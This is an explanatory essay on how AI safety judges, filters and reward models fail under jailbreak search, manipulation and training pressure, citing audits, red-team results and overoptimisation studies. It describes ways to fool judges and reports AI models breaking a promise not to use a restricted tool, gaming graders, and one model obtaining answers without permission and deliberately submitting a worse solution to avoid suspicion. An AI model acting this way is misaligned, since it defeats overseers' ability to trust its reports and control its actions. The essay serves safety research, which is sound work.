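Suppose a filter wrongly passes 1% of harmful outputs and its errors are independent. A person who wants one harmful answer can keep trying until something gets through. The chance that at least one of n harmful outputs passes is

1 − 0.99^n

If a filter catches 99% of harmful outputs and its errors are independent, the chance that it misses at least one is 63% for 100 harmful outputs and 99.996% for 1,000. A test on a random sample of harmful outputs would show only the 99% catch rate.

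Current judges can have higher error rates than this even when nobody is attacking them. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a test of how AI systems that act in the physical world handle risks, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each wrongly passed 3 of the 51 action sequences that human experts had failed, or 5.9%. At that rate, a person with 12 independent attempts would probably get a bad output past the judge, and a person with 50 would have a 95% chance.

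The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful. Two filters can each pass 1% of harmful outputs but fail in different ways. One might make its errors at random, while the other always blocks 99 kinds of harmful output and always passes the hundredth. The second filter will usually block a user who repeats one kind of request, so the formula overstates the risk in that case. But a user who tries many kinds will eventually find the one it passes, and every later attempt of that kind will succeed, both for that user and for anyone who hears about it.

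Selecting the outputs that a judge flags as harmful also distorts the count of successful jailbreaks. Suppose a method makes 10,000 attempts and only 10 of the outputs are harmful. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs will flag about 100 of them. Even if it also catches all 10 harmful ones, about 91% of the recorded successes will be false.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of jailbreaks fail for reasons like this. They distinguish the true criterion for success, which an expert might apply, from the judge used as a proxy for it, and success on a single attempt from success on the best of many. Comparing one method's single attempts with another's best of many would be like comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another. If the judge that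 decides success also picks the best output, one false positive among the outputs is enough to record a success, whereas if a different model picks, the false positive counts only when that model chooses it.

### An audit of four safety judges

Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, tested judges on outputs from this kind of search. They put 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, to four openly available models ranging from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They sent the requests unchanged and also used four published jailbreak methods. People rated 6,642 of the outputs from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 outputs themselves and hired labellers for the rest. When they reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments, they agreed with 95% of the verdicts on whether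 an output was harmful.

Four judges designed for safety work assessed the same outputs: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. For the main comparison, the researchers chose 2,746 outputs, half of them harmful, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Many of the judges' results were close to that. On unchanged requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. A different threshold for calling an output harmful would not have helped much. JailJudge's AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance, was between 0.48 and 0.64 on the Llama outputs, depending on the jailbreak method.

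Schwinn and colleagues attribute the failures to three kinds of distribution shift. Attack shift occurs because jailbreaks can produce distorted text that looks unlike the harmful answers on which developers validated the judge. Model shift occurs because models write differently, so a judge that works on one model's outputs may misjudge another's. Data shift occurs because some harms are harder to recognise than others. Subtle propaganda, for example, may be harder to recognise than explicit violence. The shifts also interact, so a developer who has measured each one separately can't predict how the judge will do on a new combination. For example, answers to unchanged requests were among the hardest to judge when they came from Llama but considerably easier when they came from the larger Gemma model.

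The judges' false positives (harmless outputs they called harmful) made jailbreaks look more successful than they were. Researchers usually count a jailbreak as successful if the judge flags any of its outputs. Schwinn and colleagues correct the success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that people also consider harmful. If the reported rate were 80% and the precision 25%, the corrected rate would be 20%. In one of their comparisons, the method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction. That method tries up to 10,000 times per request and keeps the output that seems most harmful, so false positives have many chances to occur.

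Multiplying by precision is a rough correction, because several flagged outputs for the same request are better evidence than one. With a precision of 25% and independent errors, at least one of ten flagged outputs would be harmful 94% of the time. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged outputs before counting a success. This helps less when the judge makes the same mistake across a whole type of request, because all ten verdicts may then be wrong.

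As the jailbreak methods refined their inputs, people's ratings of the outputs' harm stayed roughly level, so the refinement didn't make the outputs consistently more harmful. A training run that rewards a judge's approval applies similar pressure to a model.

### How hard the sample was

The result near 50% comes from outputs that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so it doesn't mean that these judges are useless on ordinary traffic. Most jailbreak attempts end in an obvious refusal, and labelling thousands of refusals would have used up the budget. Schwinn and colleagues therefore ran the StrongREJECT judge over the outputs first, and people labelled only those it had called harmful. People considered 1,437 of these harmful (22%) and 5,205 harmless (78%), so StrongREJECT had misjudged every harmless output in the sample. The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round.

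An AI judge's overall accuracy can be high even when it does poorly on unclear outputs. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 outputs, a judge recognises all 800 plain refusals but guesses on the 200 unclear outputs. It is right on about 90% of the full set but only about 50% of the unclear outputs.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) found that the HarmBench classifier agreed with human labels on 88% of a set of 400 outputs that included refusals. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports agreement of 82% and 90% in two settings. These figures are more relevant to a random sample of jailbreak attempts, while those of Schwinn and colleagues are more relevant to attempts selected as successes.

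But some judges also do well without the easy refusals. Mu tested six methods on 330 outputs from which earlier researchers had removed the refusals. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with people on 95% of the outputs and wrongly counted 3.9% of failed jailbreaks as successes. That is far better than chance, but less impressive than it looks, because a judge that called every jailbreak a failure would have been right 78% of the time. All 330 outputs came from GPT-4o mini, so the test didn't involve model shift.

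The audit also does not estimate how often judges miss harmful outputs in general, which is the dangerous kind of error for a filter, because nobody labelled the outputs that StrongREJECT had passed. Some of the disagreement may also come from different definitions. The labellers rated a model's willingness to comply, even if its instructions would fail in practice, while other tests measure whether an answer would actually help someone do harm. All four judges were specialised open models from 2024. Schwinn and colleagues left commercial models out of the set under attack, partly because submitting harmful requests often led to account suspensions.

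One paper suggests building tests from requests that AI judges handle more reliably. Keeping the 41 easiest of its 100 requests raised the judges' average accuracy to 70%, from a baseline that the paper reports as both 57% and 53%. The other 59 requests still describe harms that someone might want to cause, so leaving them out makes the test more accurate but means it covers fewer harms.

### Newer judges

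The model that applies a rubric can affect the result as much as the rubric does. *JailMeter* (2026), the source of the 330 outputs, found that a judge using StrongREJECT's rubric caught only 26% of the successful jailbreaks among them. Mu used the same rubric with Qwen3.8 27B, a 2026 open model, and got an F1 score of 85%, which means the judge caught at least 74%. The two set-ups may differ in other ways, but the choice of model probably explains much of the improvement.

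The most informative recent test of AI judges on jailbreak outputs comes from MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), people labelled 859 responses from 12 AI systems under attack, including responses that a judge would pass. The benchmark's group of AI judges passed 16.4% of the responses that broke the safety standard and flagged 37.9% of those that didn't, the best balance of the two errors among the combinations tested. At that miss rate, if errors were independent, there would be an 83% chance that the judges passed at least one of ten harmful responses. Maple and colleagues also left one jailbreak method out of the results because of a limitation in the judges.

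Those error rates cannot hold for the benchmark as a whole. If the judges had flagged 37.9% of its acceptable responses, they would have reported an unsafe rate of at least 37.9% even for perfectly safe systems, but the reported rate under attack was 18.65%. The labelled sample presumably contained more borderline responses than the benchmark did. The same judges can thus have very different error rates on two sets of jailbreak outputs, so researchers can't use the rates from one set to correct the results from the other. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the unsafe rates as precise. They rely more on comparisons between systems, though they note that the judges' errors may also vary by system.

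*CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety test for AI companions, provides a small example of model shift. Over all the dialogues, Claude Sonnet 5 agreed very closely with human labellers (kappa 0.95) and GPT-4o agreed well (0.78). When Gemini 3.8 Flash played the companion, kappa fell to 0.79 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.11 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o still called about as many of these dialogues unsafe as people did (5.5% against 4.7%). With about 130 dialogues, that is seven against six, and a kappa of 0.11 implies that only one dialogue was flagged by both. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but it shows that a judge can flag nearly the same number of dialogues as people do while choosing mostly different ones.

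Newer models aren't always closer to human judgement. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini agreed with human labels on 93% of 200 responses, while the much newer Claude Sonnet 5 agreed on 82%. But in 13 of its 14 errors, GPT-4o-mini called an unsafe response safe, which is the kind of error an attacker looks for.

Some frontier judges have perfect scores on small checks. For *HandsOnAid* (2026), a test of a first-aid assistant, researchers planted a dangerous instruction in each of six answers. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and two other judges caught all six. By the earlier formula for error-free verdicts, a judge that catches six out of six could still have a miss rate as high as 39%. The researchers planted the instructions to check that the judges worked at all. They didn't search for dangerous instructions that the judges would miss.

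*Gaming the Judge* (2026) tests whether ordinary accuracy predicts resistance to manipulation. Nine judges, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, assessed 800 records of AI agents carrying out tasks on websites. The researchers then changed the agents' written reasoning, but not their actions or the screenshots, and the judges counted more failed tasks as successes. The most effective changes raised the share of failed tasks judged successful by 20 to 30 percentage points for GPT-4o. Another kind of change raised it by 7.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 7.5 points for OpenAI's o4-mini, which more than doubled o4-mini's error rate. Most of the judges had been about equally accurate on the original records, so a developer could not have used their ordinary scores to decide which one to trust.

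A judge that gives consistent verdicts may still be easy to manipulate. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini as judges choosing the better of two answers. The judges changed 1% of their verdicts when the question was repeated, but 49% when a follow-up message argued for the answer they had rejected. In a second test, the message argued for an answer chosen without regard to the judge's verdict, and 19% of verdicts changed. The judges stated a confidence of at least 70 out of 100 every time, so low confidence didn't identify the weak verdicts. Both judges are old models, and a developer can avoid this particular problem by accepting the first verdict and not allowing replies to the judge.

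### Retrained judges and detectors

Developers can train a judge on its known failures. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that some reward models trained this way almost never accepted the bad answers that had fooled earlier judges, and remained about as good as GPT-4o at ordinary judging. This is strong evidence of protection against a failure the developers already knew about, but they would need to test separately for protection against a new one.

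The survey also describes an experiment with seven defences. One of the two most effective was a separate AI detector that looks for manipulation, which requires extra computation. The other changes how the judge's input is split into pieces of text, but it made the judge less accurate on ordinary cases. Changing only a judge's instructions could alter its resistance by up to 40 percentage points, so a developer who rewrites them has to test the defence again.

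Warning AI judges about manipulation is an easy but partial defence. *Gaming the Judge* tested a warning that told judges not to trust the agents' reasoning. With the warning, manipulation raised GPT-4o's share of wrongly accepted tasks by 18 percentage points instead of 27. For Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, the rise was about 3 points instead of 7.5. Rubrics helped less consistently. The judges that were harder to fool often recognised fewer of the tasks that the agents had actually completed.

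Anthropic has published more detail about a defence that is in use. The original *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) were two filters, one for users' requests and one for the model's answers. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples based on written rules about permitted and forbidden content, and human testers then spent thousands of hours trying to get past them. Later testing found failures that are hard to spot unless the request and the answer are read together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore used a single filter that reads both. Judges in earlier experiments similarly did better when they saw the source of a claim.

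That filter took 50% more compute to run, so the researchers added a lighter one that screens all traffic and passes on only the suspicious exchanges. In the final version, the screening is done by a probe, a small detector that reads the protected model's internal activity. The model computes this activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no compute.

People tested each version by looking for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A strategy that worked for more than five of the questions counted as a serious failure.

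| Version | Computing cost | Serious failures found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate filters | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter first | 28% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost clearly fell, and the final version also refuses less ordinary traffic than the first. The gain in security is less certain because serious failures are so rare. At the oldest version's failure rate, testers would find an average of 3.7 serious failures in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The testers' skill, the questions and the rewards also changed between some tests, so attempts on different versions aren't strictly comparable.

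The probe did hold up on attacks from testers whose work was not used to train it. Cunningham and colleagues tried it on about 7,000 of these testers' exchanges, and about 1.4% of the attacks got through. But the testers had written their attacks earlier, so they weren't looking for the probe's weaknesses.

If one group of testers fails to find a filter's weaknesses, that is weak evidence that a more skilled group would also fail. Nobody in Anthropic's reward programme found a strategy that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions from the version with the lightweight first filter, but experts outside the programme found strategies that worked across the questions, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a strategy that got even half-detailed answers to all eight questions from the final version.

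A judge's developers can also keep its details secret. Maple and colleagues don't publish their judges' instructions or say which models they used, because developers could use that information to tune a system to get favourable verdicts instead of meeting the safety standard. Secrecy makes such tuning harder, but a person who can see the verdicts can still learn what passes by trial and error. It also means only authorised reviewers can look for the judges' weaknesses.

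### Panels of judges

A panel of AI judges helps if an output that fools one judge is unlikely to fool the others. Suppose two filters each miss 5% of harmful outputs, and a developer blocks anything that either one flags. If their errors are independent, the pair misses 0.25%, but if both miss the same outputs, the pair still misses 5%. The developer also has to accept false positives from both filters.

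The four judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* shared many of their errors. Schwinn and colleagues scored the judges' agreement on each output as

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of judges that called the output harmful. A unanimous verdict scores 1, a three-to-one split about 0.19 and an even split 0. For several of the 100 requests, the average score was close to 1 although most of the verdicts were wrong. Averaging the judges' harm scores didn't produce a clear relationship with the human ratings either. When the other three judges were all wrong about an output, the remaining judge usually was too. One judge was right in only 17% of such cases.

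Panels of stronger models have a similar problem even when nobody is trying to fool them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of φ, the panel contains about as much information as this number of independent judges:

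k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39 between the nine judges, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the figure above 2.6. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and right about 290 of those, or 91%. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. An attacker might do even better than these figures suggest by searching for outputs that the judges get wrong together.

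Judges on a panel can also disagree because they apply different criteria. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) had seven safety judges assess 563,000 responses, most of them to adversarial requests, and found low agreement (a kappa of 0.23). Some judges looked for compliance with the request, and others for content from a list of harmful categories. A majority vote combines these criteria, and someone still has to decide which one the developer wants. Disagreement can help to choose cases for people to review, but reviewing only disputed cases would miss the outputs that all the judges get wrong.

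Cunningham and colleagues found that combining their probe with an external filter let fewer jailbreak attempts through than combining two external filters, and used less compute. The probe and the filter also gave less similar scores on these attempts than the two external filters did. The researchers chose the weights for combining the scores on the same data they used for the test, which can make the result look better than it is, but equal weights did nearly as well. A second judge therefore seems to add more when it works from different evidence than when it is another model reading the same text.

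### What human testers and labellers add

Human testers look for failures that nobody has put in the training data. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a paper led by the AI security company Gray Swan AI, reports on a public contest in which 464 people tried to manipulate AI agents through material the agents read. They made 272,000 attempts on 13 frontier models and succeeded 8,648 times. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contest tested agents rather than judges, but repeated attempts make a success more likely against either. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, 200 independent attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

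The search for successful attacks may need fewer people in future. The experts who got past Anthropic's filter already used automated tools, and a model can make far more attempts than a person. Cunningham and colleagues also used models to judge which attempts succeeded. The models wrote a rubric for each forbidden question and graded the answers against it. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as an answer from an unprotected model. The number of serious failures recorded therefore depends partly on the accuracy of another AI judge. The grader might miss the same harmful content that the filter missed, and the test would then record a successful attack as unsuccessful. People could label a sample of the answers to find out how often this happens.

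People also find these outputs hard to label. Nine reviewers labelled the first 40 responses for the MLCommons benchmark. Their agreement was high on whether a response broke the standard (0.88), but lower on the two questions behind that verdict, which were whether the response treated the harmful act as acceptable (0.54) and whether it gave practical help (0.63). One reviewer then labelled each of the other 819 responses, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be mistakes in the human labels.

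The choice of outputs to label also affects what human labels can reveal. Schwinn and colleagues labelled only flagged outputs, which let them show that many jailbreaks counted as successful were not real. To learn what a filter misses, a developer also has to have people label some of the outputs it passed. The sample also needs outputs from many models. Maple and colleagues found that human labels seemed to vary more with the system that wrote the response than with the person labelling it, and they plan to draw their next set from more systems.

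## Training a model against an AI judge

Training a model against an AI judge can exploit the judge's errors even when nobody intends to fool it, because training reinforces high-scoring outputs whatever the reason for the score. Suppose a judge of medical answers gives an extra point to any answer that cites a clinical trial, without checking that the trial exists. A model that occasionally invents a trial scores higher when it does, so training makes invented trials more common. This differs from an attack on a filter, where a person needs only one success among many attempts, because each success in training makes the model more likely to repeat the error in later answers.

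### Quality and error in the judge's score

A judge's score is the true quality of an output plus the judge's error. Training raises the sum, and how much of the rise is real depends on which part varies more from one output to the next. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which the errors are independent of quality and both follow a bell curve:

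expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × V_Q / (V_Q + V_E)

V_Q is the variance of quality and V_E is the variance of the judge's error. If they are equal, half of every extra point in the judge's score reflects better quality. If V_E is nine times V_Q, only a tenth does. This share could shrink as a model improves, because answers that are nearly all good differ less in quality while the judge's errors may vary as much as before.

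Random mistakes in labels can cancel out, but a trained reward model makes the same error every time it scores the same output, so training can keep exploiting that error.

In this simple case, quality still rises with the score, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues attribute falls in quality mostly to outputs that no longer resemble the ones the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, the reward model may give longer answers higher scores in general, and the language model then pads its answers past the point where length helps. The researchers had seen this in other experiments.

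A rubric leaves less room for this kind of error, but training on rubric scores favours the criteria that are easiest to meet and doesn't discourage faults that no criterion mentions. In *RubricArmor*, for example, wrong answers got full marks. Suppose the rubric for a question about chest pain rewards naming suitable drugs but doesn't mention interactions between them. A model can then raise its score by naming more drugs, and some of its answers will recommend a dangerous combination.

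### How true quality rises and falls

Gao and colleagues needed far more labels to measure overoptimisation than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used these comparisons to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and scored the results with the large one, so "true quality" in their curves means the large reward model's score.

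One way to optimise is to sample n answers and keep the one that the small reward model scores highest. True quality then follows this curve:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

- R is the gain in true quality over the starting model.
- d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. For the best of n samples, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.
- α sets how fast quality rises at first.
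- β sets how quickly overoptimisation eats into the gain.

Gao and colleagues fitted α and β to their data, and both depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gain peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and returns to zero at d = 10. Reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion samples, so a developer who picks the best of a few hundred answers would not see the decline. With a worse reward model, for which β = 0.25, the gain peaks at d = 2, which takes about 150 samples. The researchers chose the formula using up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 (d ≈ 3.2).

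For reinforcement learning, the curve that fitted best was

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

with its own values of α and β. If α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, the gain peaks at about 1.8 when d is 4.5 and returns to zero at about 12.2. Reinforcement learning needs more divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same gain, but it can also take a model much further from its starting point.

Reward models held up better under optimisation when they were larger or trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, they were barely better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters overoptimised no more than one with 1.2 billion, which is mildly reassuring. But Gao and colleagues tested only those two sizes, and they warn that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

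Overoptimization also occurs without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preference labels, and measured quality by GPT-4's preferences. The curve that describes overoptimization in reinforcement learning fitted these methods too. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

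### How far a given number of labels can go

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of labels. Under simplified assumptions, they proved a limit on the gain in true quality:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality among possible answers, K is the permitted divergence (d² in the earlier notation), M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The formula takes the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM). Once K exceeds the logarithm, the labels provide no further information, and further optimisation can only exploit the reward model's errors.

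The test used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, and small reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain rose roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels were free of error. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

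The test is somewhat indirect, because Aouad and colleagues chose among or reweighted answers that a model had already produced and did not train a model. For the smallest reward model, a logarithm fitted almost as well as the square root of a logarithm. With either curve, adding more labels on the starting model's outputs brings quickly diminishing returns. The limit assumes that the developer chooses all the comparisons in advance, so it does not apply to labels collected on new outputs during training.

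### Models that work out what the grader rewards

The model that made up clinical trials found the judge's mistake by trial and error. A more capable model may instead reason about what its grader (a reward model, test or monitor) rewards and act accordingly, which researchers call reward-seeking. Reward-hacking is getting a high score by doing something the designers did not intend, and either can occur without the other. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a program that learned to spin a boat in circles in a video game, which was reward-hacking even though the program had no concept of reward. A coding model that solves a problem properly because a grader would probably catch it cheating on its tests is reward-seeking without reward-hacking.

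That coding model looks exactly like a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, separate the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They train two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one set, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way of writing a loop in Python), while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, defines the result as

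grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when the developer prefers them

A model that follows its grader has a positive gap. The researchers put the preferences in training documents rather than in the prompt because a model might disbelieve a strange claim in its prompt or recognise it as a test.

They applied the method to checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The average grader gap grew over the run. When the documents put users in conflict with developers or with a fictional law, the gap changed much less, so the model was not simply becoming more obedient to everyone.

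In another test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needs to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87% before it saw any documents. Its honesty depended mostly on whether it believed honesty would score well.

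To check the method, Højmark and colleagues measured the grader gap in two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. The gap was 86 percentage points for the trained gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. It changed far less for Kimi K2.5, consistent with Redwood's view that this model had learned to reward-hack only weakly.

The o3 checkpoints are not a released product, and the documents described graders for tasks with verifiable answers, so the study does not show that AI judges are especially likely to cause reward-seeking. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. The two training runs may differ in length or task variety, and either could matter.

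In theory, more varied training could encourage reward-seeking, because a trick that fools one grader helps only on that grader's tasks, whereas reasoning about what the grader wants can help on all of them. This happens in the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, where with enough diversity, reward-seeking comes to dominate even if the model rarely reasons that way at the start. If real training works the same way, the usual remedy for a model that has learned a narrow trick, which is to vary its training, could also make it more likely to seek reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, provides a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help researchers test such arguments.

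Reading a model's reasoning catches only some of this behaviour. In tests designed to elicit it, the two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Højmark and colleagues also report a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos, in which the model obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model like that could exploit an AI judge's errors even if they had never come up in training, as long as it could guess what they were.

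### Why a fixed judge ages

An AI judge can become less accurate without changing, because training changes the answers it judges. Suppose that 2% of a model's medical answers cite an invented trial when training begins, and that the judge gets all of these wrong and every other answer right. Its accuracy is 98%. If training raises the share of such answers to 60%, the judge's accuracy falls to 40%, and the developer's original measurement no longer applies.

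Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured a milder loss of accuracy when judges assess stronger models than those they were trained on. They sorted nine language models into a weaker, mostly older group, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of competition mathematics problems, and a stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. They then trained three small judges, each with three methods, to pick the correct solution from a pair. Judges trained on the weaker group's solutions were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on the stronger group's. Training on the stronger group's solutions instead raised their accuracy on that group by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

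The main problem seems to be that judges are unfamiliar with stronger models' solutions, rather than that stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. In eight of the nine cases, judges trained on the stronger group's solutions did better on those than on the weaker group's. Nearly all the judges were also less accurate on questions they had not seen in training, in one case by 10 points.

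Singh and colleagues did not train any language model against their judges. The stronger models wrote different solutions for reasons unrelated to the judge, whereas training against a judge pushes a model towards outputs the judge overrates. A judge used as a training signal could therefore lose accuracy faster than these figures suggest.

### When a model judges itself

In self-rewarding training, the model scores its own outputs and learns from the scores. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by Weizhe Yuan and colleagues at Meta, made the method well known and reported that repeated rounds improved both the model's answers and its judging. The answers also became much longer, and the main evidence that they had improved came from another AI judge.

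The method works when a model recognises good answers more reliably than it produces them. Suppose a model answers half of a set of questions correctly. It writes two answers to each question, and when exactly one of them is right, it chooses that one 70% of the time. If q is its accuracy and a is the 70%, the share of correct answers among those it chooses is

q² + 2q(1 − q)a = 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 60%

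If training on the chosen answers raises the model's accuracy to 60% and the judging stays as good, a second round raises it to 70% and a third to 78%. The model has become more consistent at something it could already do some of the time, without receiving any new information.

The same arithmetic can also lower accuracy. If the model picks the right answer only 40% of the time when judging its own answers to some type of question, its accuracy falls from 50% to 45%, then 40%, then 35%. Each round strengthens the model's initial preference. Its scores for its own answers don't show the decline, because it chooses the answers it prefers whether accuracy is rising or falling.

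Self-judging cannot add a fact that the model lacks. Similarly, in *No Free Labels*, GPT-4o's own answers did not help as references on questions it could not answer. Aouad and colleagues prove a limit that leads to a similar, more abstract conclusion. With no comparisons, M is zero, so the log term is log(1), or zero, and there is no gain however much optimisation follows. However, their starting model has no information about quality, while a real language model has learned a good deal from human text and earlier labels. Self-rewarding training can exhaust the gains from that knowledge, but it cannot add new knowledge unless the judge gets something the writer did not have, such as test results or a search engine.

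### Which remedies need people

The most common remedy is to limit how far the model diverges from the starting model, as Lee and colleagues did with a penalty in their comparison of human and AI labels. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, such a penalty had the same effect as stopping early. For a given divergence, it raised the small reward model's score but not true quality, though they suspect this result depends on their settings. A limit can thus keep training from going far past the point where true quality peaks, but it doesn't raise that peak.

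The developer also has to know where quality peaks, and the judge's score does not show this because it keeps rising after quality has begun to fall. Where no mechanical check exists, people have to grade outputs from several points in the run. Aouad and colleagues suggest letting the permitted divergence grow with the logarithm of pM, but a developer doesn't know p in advance. Divergence is also a crude measure, since a small, targeted change can alter a model's behaviour more than a large, untargeted one.

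Combining several reward models requires no extra human labels if the developer trains them all on the same data. One method rewards each output with the lowest score from any model, so an answer that scores 9, 8 and 3 gets 3. Aouad and colleagues note that such methods can reduce the harm from overoptimisation. The title of one paper they cite, by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Combining models does not correct an error they all share, and reward models trained on the same labels could easily share a bias towards answers that cite trials. As with panels of judges, the developer needs verdicts from another source to detect a shared error.

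Retraining the judge deals with ageing more directly. Singh and colleagues found that a developer can update an existing judge instead of training a new one. They further trained judges built on the weaker models' solutions, this time using the stronger models' solutions. Two of the three came within a point of a judge trained only on the stronger models' solutions, and the third was 3.3 points behind. The correct verdicts came from answer keys, so in mathematics a developer can repeat this for every new model without new human labels. In medicine there is usually no such key, so a person or a better judge has to supply the verdicts.

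Fresh human labels combine a retrained judge with new information. People compare outputs from the current model, the developer trains a new reward model on their verdicts, and the run continues. If a run covers a total distance d and uses k reward models in turn, Gao and colleagues predict that the final gain increases by

β × d × log k

With the earlier values for reinforcement learning, the gain at d = 12.2 would be zero with a single reward model and about 6.8 with four used in succession. The researchers did not test this prediction. It assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up, and it cannot hold for unlimited k. Fresh labels would also not reduce the ordinary noise in a judge's scores, which slows the rise in quality from the start. Still, the formula explains why the timing of labels could matter as much as their number. Labels on outputs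 from halfway through a run can reveal the invented trials, which were too rare to notice at the beginning.

The formula works even if the labels don't come from people. In both sets of experiments with small reward models, a larger model produced every label, so the curves show how a weak judge's scores diverge from a stronger judge's. A developer could likewise use a slow, expensive AI judge to refresh a fast one. But the best available judge has no stronger model to correct it, and a model trained against it indirectly will still end up exploiting its errors. Gao and colleagues also point out that labels can differ from what people want, a source of overoptimisation that their experiments could not capture.

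None of these remedies removes reward-seeking, because a reward-seeking model can satisfy fresh human labels as easily as old AI labels. Højmark and colleagues recommend testing checkpoints for reward-seeking during training. Their coding test needs almost no human labelling, since a program can count list comprehensions, but people still have to decide which conflicts to test, such as keeping a promise versus finishing the job.

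## Whether people supply what AI judges lack

An AI judge's failure is a reason to bring in people only if they do better than the judge or make different mistakes. A person who accepts as many wrong answers as the judge can still catch some that the judge misses, provided they don't accept the same ones. On some questions, people's views may also matter because what they want determines which answer is right.

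### What a second judge adds

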